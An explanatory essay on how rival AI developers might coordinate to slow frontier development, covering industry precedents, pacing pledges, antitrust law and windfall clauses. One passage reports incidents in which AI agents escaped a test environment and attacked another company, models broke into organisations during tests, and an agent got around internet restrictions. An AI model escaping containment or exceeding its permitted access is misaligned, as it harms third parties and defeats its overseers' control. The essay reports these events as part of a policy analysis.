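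Carmakers have also cooperated to do less for the public. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, recalls a European fine on carmakers that agreed not to go beyond emissions rules. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had the technology to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, but they agreed not to compete on it, which removed the competitive reward for making cleaner cars. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement.

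### Shared data in drug discovery

Drug companies have found ways to learn from each other's data without seeing it. Between 2019 and 2022, ten large companies in a project called MELLODDY trained models to predict how molecules behave, using data on more than 21 million molecules. The project used federated learning, in which each company trains a shared model on its own computers and passes on only its updates to the model, in protected form.

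Heyndrickx and colleagues reported in 2023 that the shared models made better predictions than models each company could train alone. Predictions improved most for safety tests and for how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. In 2025 AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and other companies began a similar project to improve an open model like AlphaFold 3 with their private protein structures.

These projects work partly because the companies do not compete over the knowledge they share. A drug company profits from its patented molecule, which it can keep secret from its partners while they all get better at avoiding toxic ones. Refusing to join would not get a company to market any sooner. Safety knowledge is harder to separate from the product in AI, because methods that make a model follow instructions reliably also make it easier to sell.

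### What AI developers have tried

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that the charter doesn't define which projects qualify or what counts as close. A rival therefore cannot tell when OpenAI would have to keep the promise.

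OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated more modestly in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models that were already public, so neither learned much about what the other was developing. Felstead also describes an arrangement for sharing safety information among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The forum has published few details of how the arrangement works.

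Anthropic had separately pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, Semafor reported, and its new policy did not commit it to pause when it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Pausing exposes a company to being overtaken unless it is well ahead of its rivals.

The 1,386 industry employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July 2026, described the same obstacle. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research.

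The companies paused some work that summer, mainly in response to their own accidents. In July about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training after its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after another agent got around internet restrictions, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra.

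These pauses show that developers will sometimes give up speed, but they are weak evidence of cooperation, because a company that has lost control of its own software has good reasons to stop regardless of what its rivals do.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a joint effort on September 12 in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". His plan had three steps:

1. Companies would give outside evaluators continuing access to their internal work, much like that of employees.
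2. Companies would coordinate the pace of development.
3. Governments would cooperate internationally.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours, the leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down. An agreement without Meta would leave the others exposed to a wealthy competitor.

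On Fudenberg and Koh's account, evaluators are a sensible first step because rivals can sustain pacing more easily when they can see progress that would otherwise be hidden. However, evaluators would have to tell companies enough to expose a rival's cheating without giving away its trade secrets.

At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These measures could reveal unsafe work, but they don't require the companies to slow down.

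On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no accident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were making the same move. Smaller research projects continued. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

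This restraint was a greater sacrifice than signing a statement. Since early 2024 the typical leading model had held first place on Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, so a six-week delay could make Anthropic miss a turn in first place. But Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion from its share sale less than two weeks earlier and could afford the delay better than most companies. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the lost time the smaller projects will recover.

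Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good practices to attract staff and customers. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's success also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He adds that, by Amodei's account, a company can set this example from second place. If so, a company that wants to influence the industry has a reason to stay near the front but does not need to be first.

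### Competition law

Governments normally want rivals to compete. Askell and colleagues note that a price war is also a collective action problem, but customers benefit when firms fail to solve it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law passed in 1890, therefore bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output without asking whether they did any good. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

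An agreement to develop AI more slowly looks like an agreement to limit output. Felstead examined four kinds of pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 for models that fail tests for dangerous capabilities.

| Kind of pause | Legal risk, in Felstead's view |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails | Considerable, because a court may treat it as a limit on output |
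| Companies use the same auditor, and all pause if it reports a failure | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help their defence |
| A law requires companies to pause | None under competition law |

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need no contract to pace themselves. Each firm watches the other and slows down only while the other does. The legal risk of such separate decisions is low because American courts have refused to treat parallel behaviour as illegal by itself. However, a public promise to match a rival's restraint is closer to an agreement, and a company's lawyers may advise against it.

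Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss joint limits on their pace, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption.

Officials were sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate safety work doesn't need one because the law doesn't prohibit such work. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that the government could build on a 2014 statement that companies can generally share technical information about cyberattacks. In November the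 U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a coordinated slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

The sceptics have a good case on sharing test results, accident reports and information about security threats, but a weaker one on agreements about pace, which the 2014 statement doesn't settle. Holland & Knight points out that existing laws on joint research offer only partial protection. New federal guidance wouldn't remove the risk of lawsuits either, because state governments and private companies can also sue. A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid the problem, and Amodei called for federal legislation in his November essay.

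### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that leading companies would use it to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Loupia reported that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has accused the companies of forming a cartel.

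Leading companies could profit from a slowdown that made nobody safer. Suppose two developers each spend $40 billion a year on new models, mostly to keep up with each other. If both cut that spending by a quarter, each saves $10 billion and neither loses customers to the other. A company's willingness to slow down is therefore poor evidence that it is worried about safety.

But pacing can also help competitors catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader slows down while the follower races to draw level. The best open-weight models recently trailed the leading closed models by about four months. If the leaders halved their speed and the open developers did not, the gap would close in eight months.

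Whether a rule protects the leaders depends on whom it restricts. A limit on only the most capable models would leave newcomers free to build models up to that limit, while an expensive licence for every developer would hurt small companies most. The leaders have reason to prefer rules that also stop others from overtaking them. Those rules also do the most to protect the leaders' profits, so a government cannot easily make pacing attractive to them without giving its critics something to object to.

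A safety agreement between rivals could at least forbid any discussion of prices or customers, limit only dangerous capabilities, and end those limits once developers meet a published safety standard. Outside evaluators could check whether the companies were using the extra time for safety work.

### Making the prize smaller

Another approach is to reduce what the winner gains. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. One illustrative version would have taken nothing from profits below 0.1 percent of the world's economic output and half of any profits above 10 percent. Since 0.1 percent of world output is more than $100 billion, companies that earn ordinary profits from AI would owe nothing.

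A clause of this kind reduces what a firm gains by launching first, but not what it loses if its rival does. In the original robotaxi example, the first mover gets 70 of the total profit of 100. Suppose it must give charity three-quarters of anything above an equal share of 50, which comes to 15. A firm that launches early while its rival finishes testing then keeps 55, or 49 after subtracting the average cost of an accident, so it would rather wait and earn 50. But if the rival launches early, a firm that waits still earns only 30, compared with 44 if it launches too. Each firm will therefore wait only if it trusts the other to wait too.

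Paying the 15 to the losing firm would solve both problems. A firm that waited while its rival launched early would then earn 45, more than the 44 it would get by also launching early, so both firms would wait whatever each expected the other to do. This has the same effect as reducing the first mover's share from 70 to 55 percent. However, competition authorities would be suspicious of rivals that shared their profits, and the payment might weaken each firm's incentive to make a better product.

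A windfall clause would also have to bind a company that had become extremely rich and powerful. Han and colleagues think the clause would need substantial new legal mechanisms, whereas firms could enforce safety promises through ordinary contracts. Those contracts would still have to comply with competition law.

Regulators can sometimes reduce the reward for being first without any agreement between firms. A city could set one opening date for every robotaxi company that had passed its tests by then, so that being ready a month early would win no passengers. A company running late might still rush to meet the date, but this would gain it nothing if the city enforced its tests strictly. Doing the same for general-purpose AI models would require a regulator with the power to decide when a model was ready for release, and no American agency has that power.
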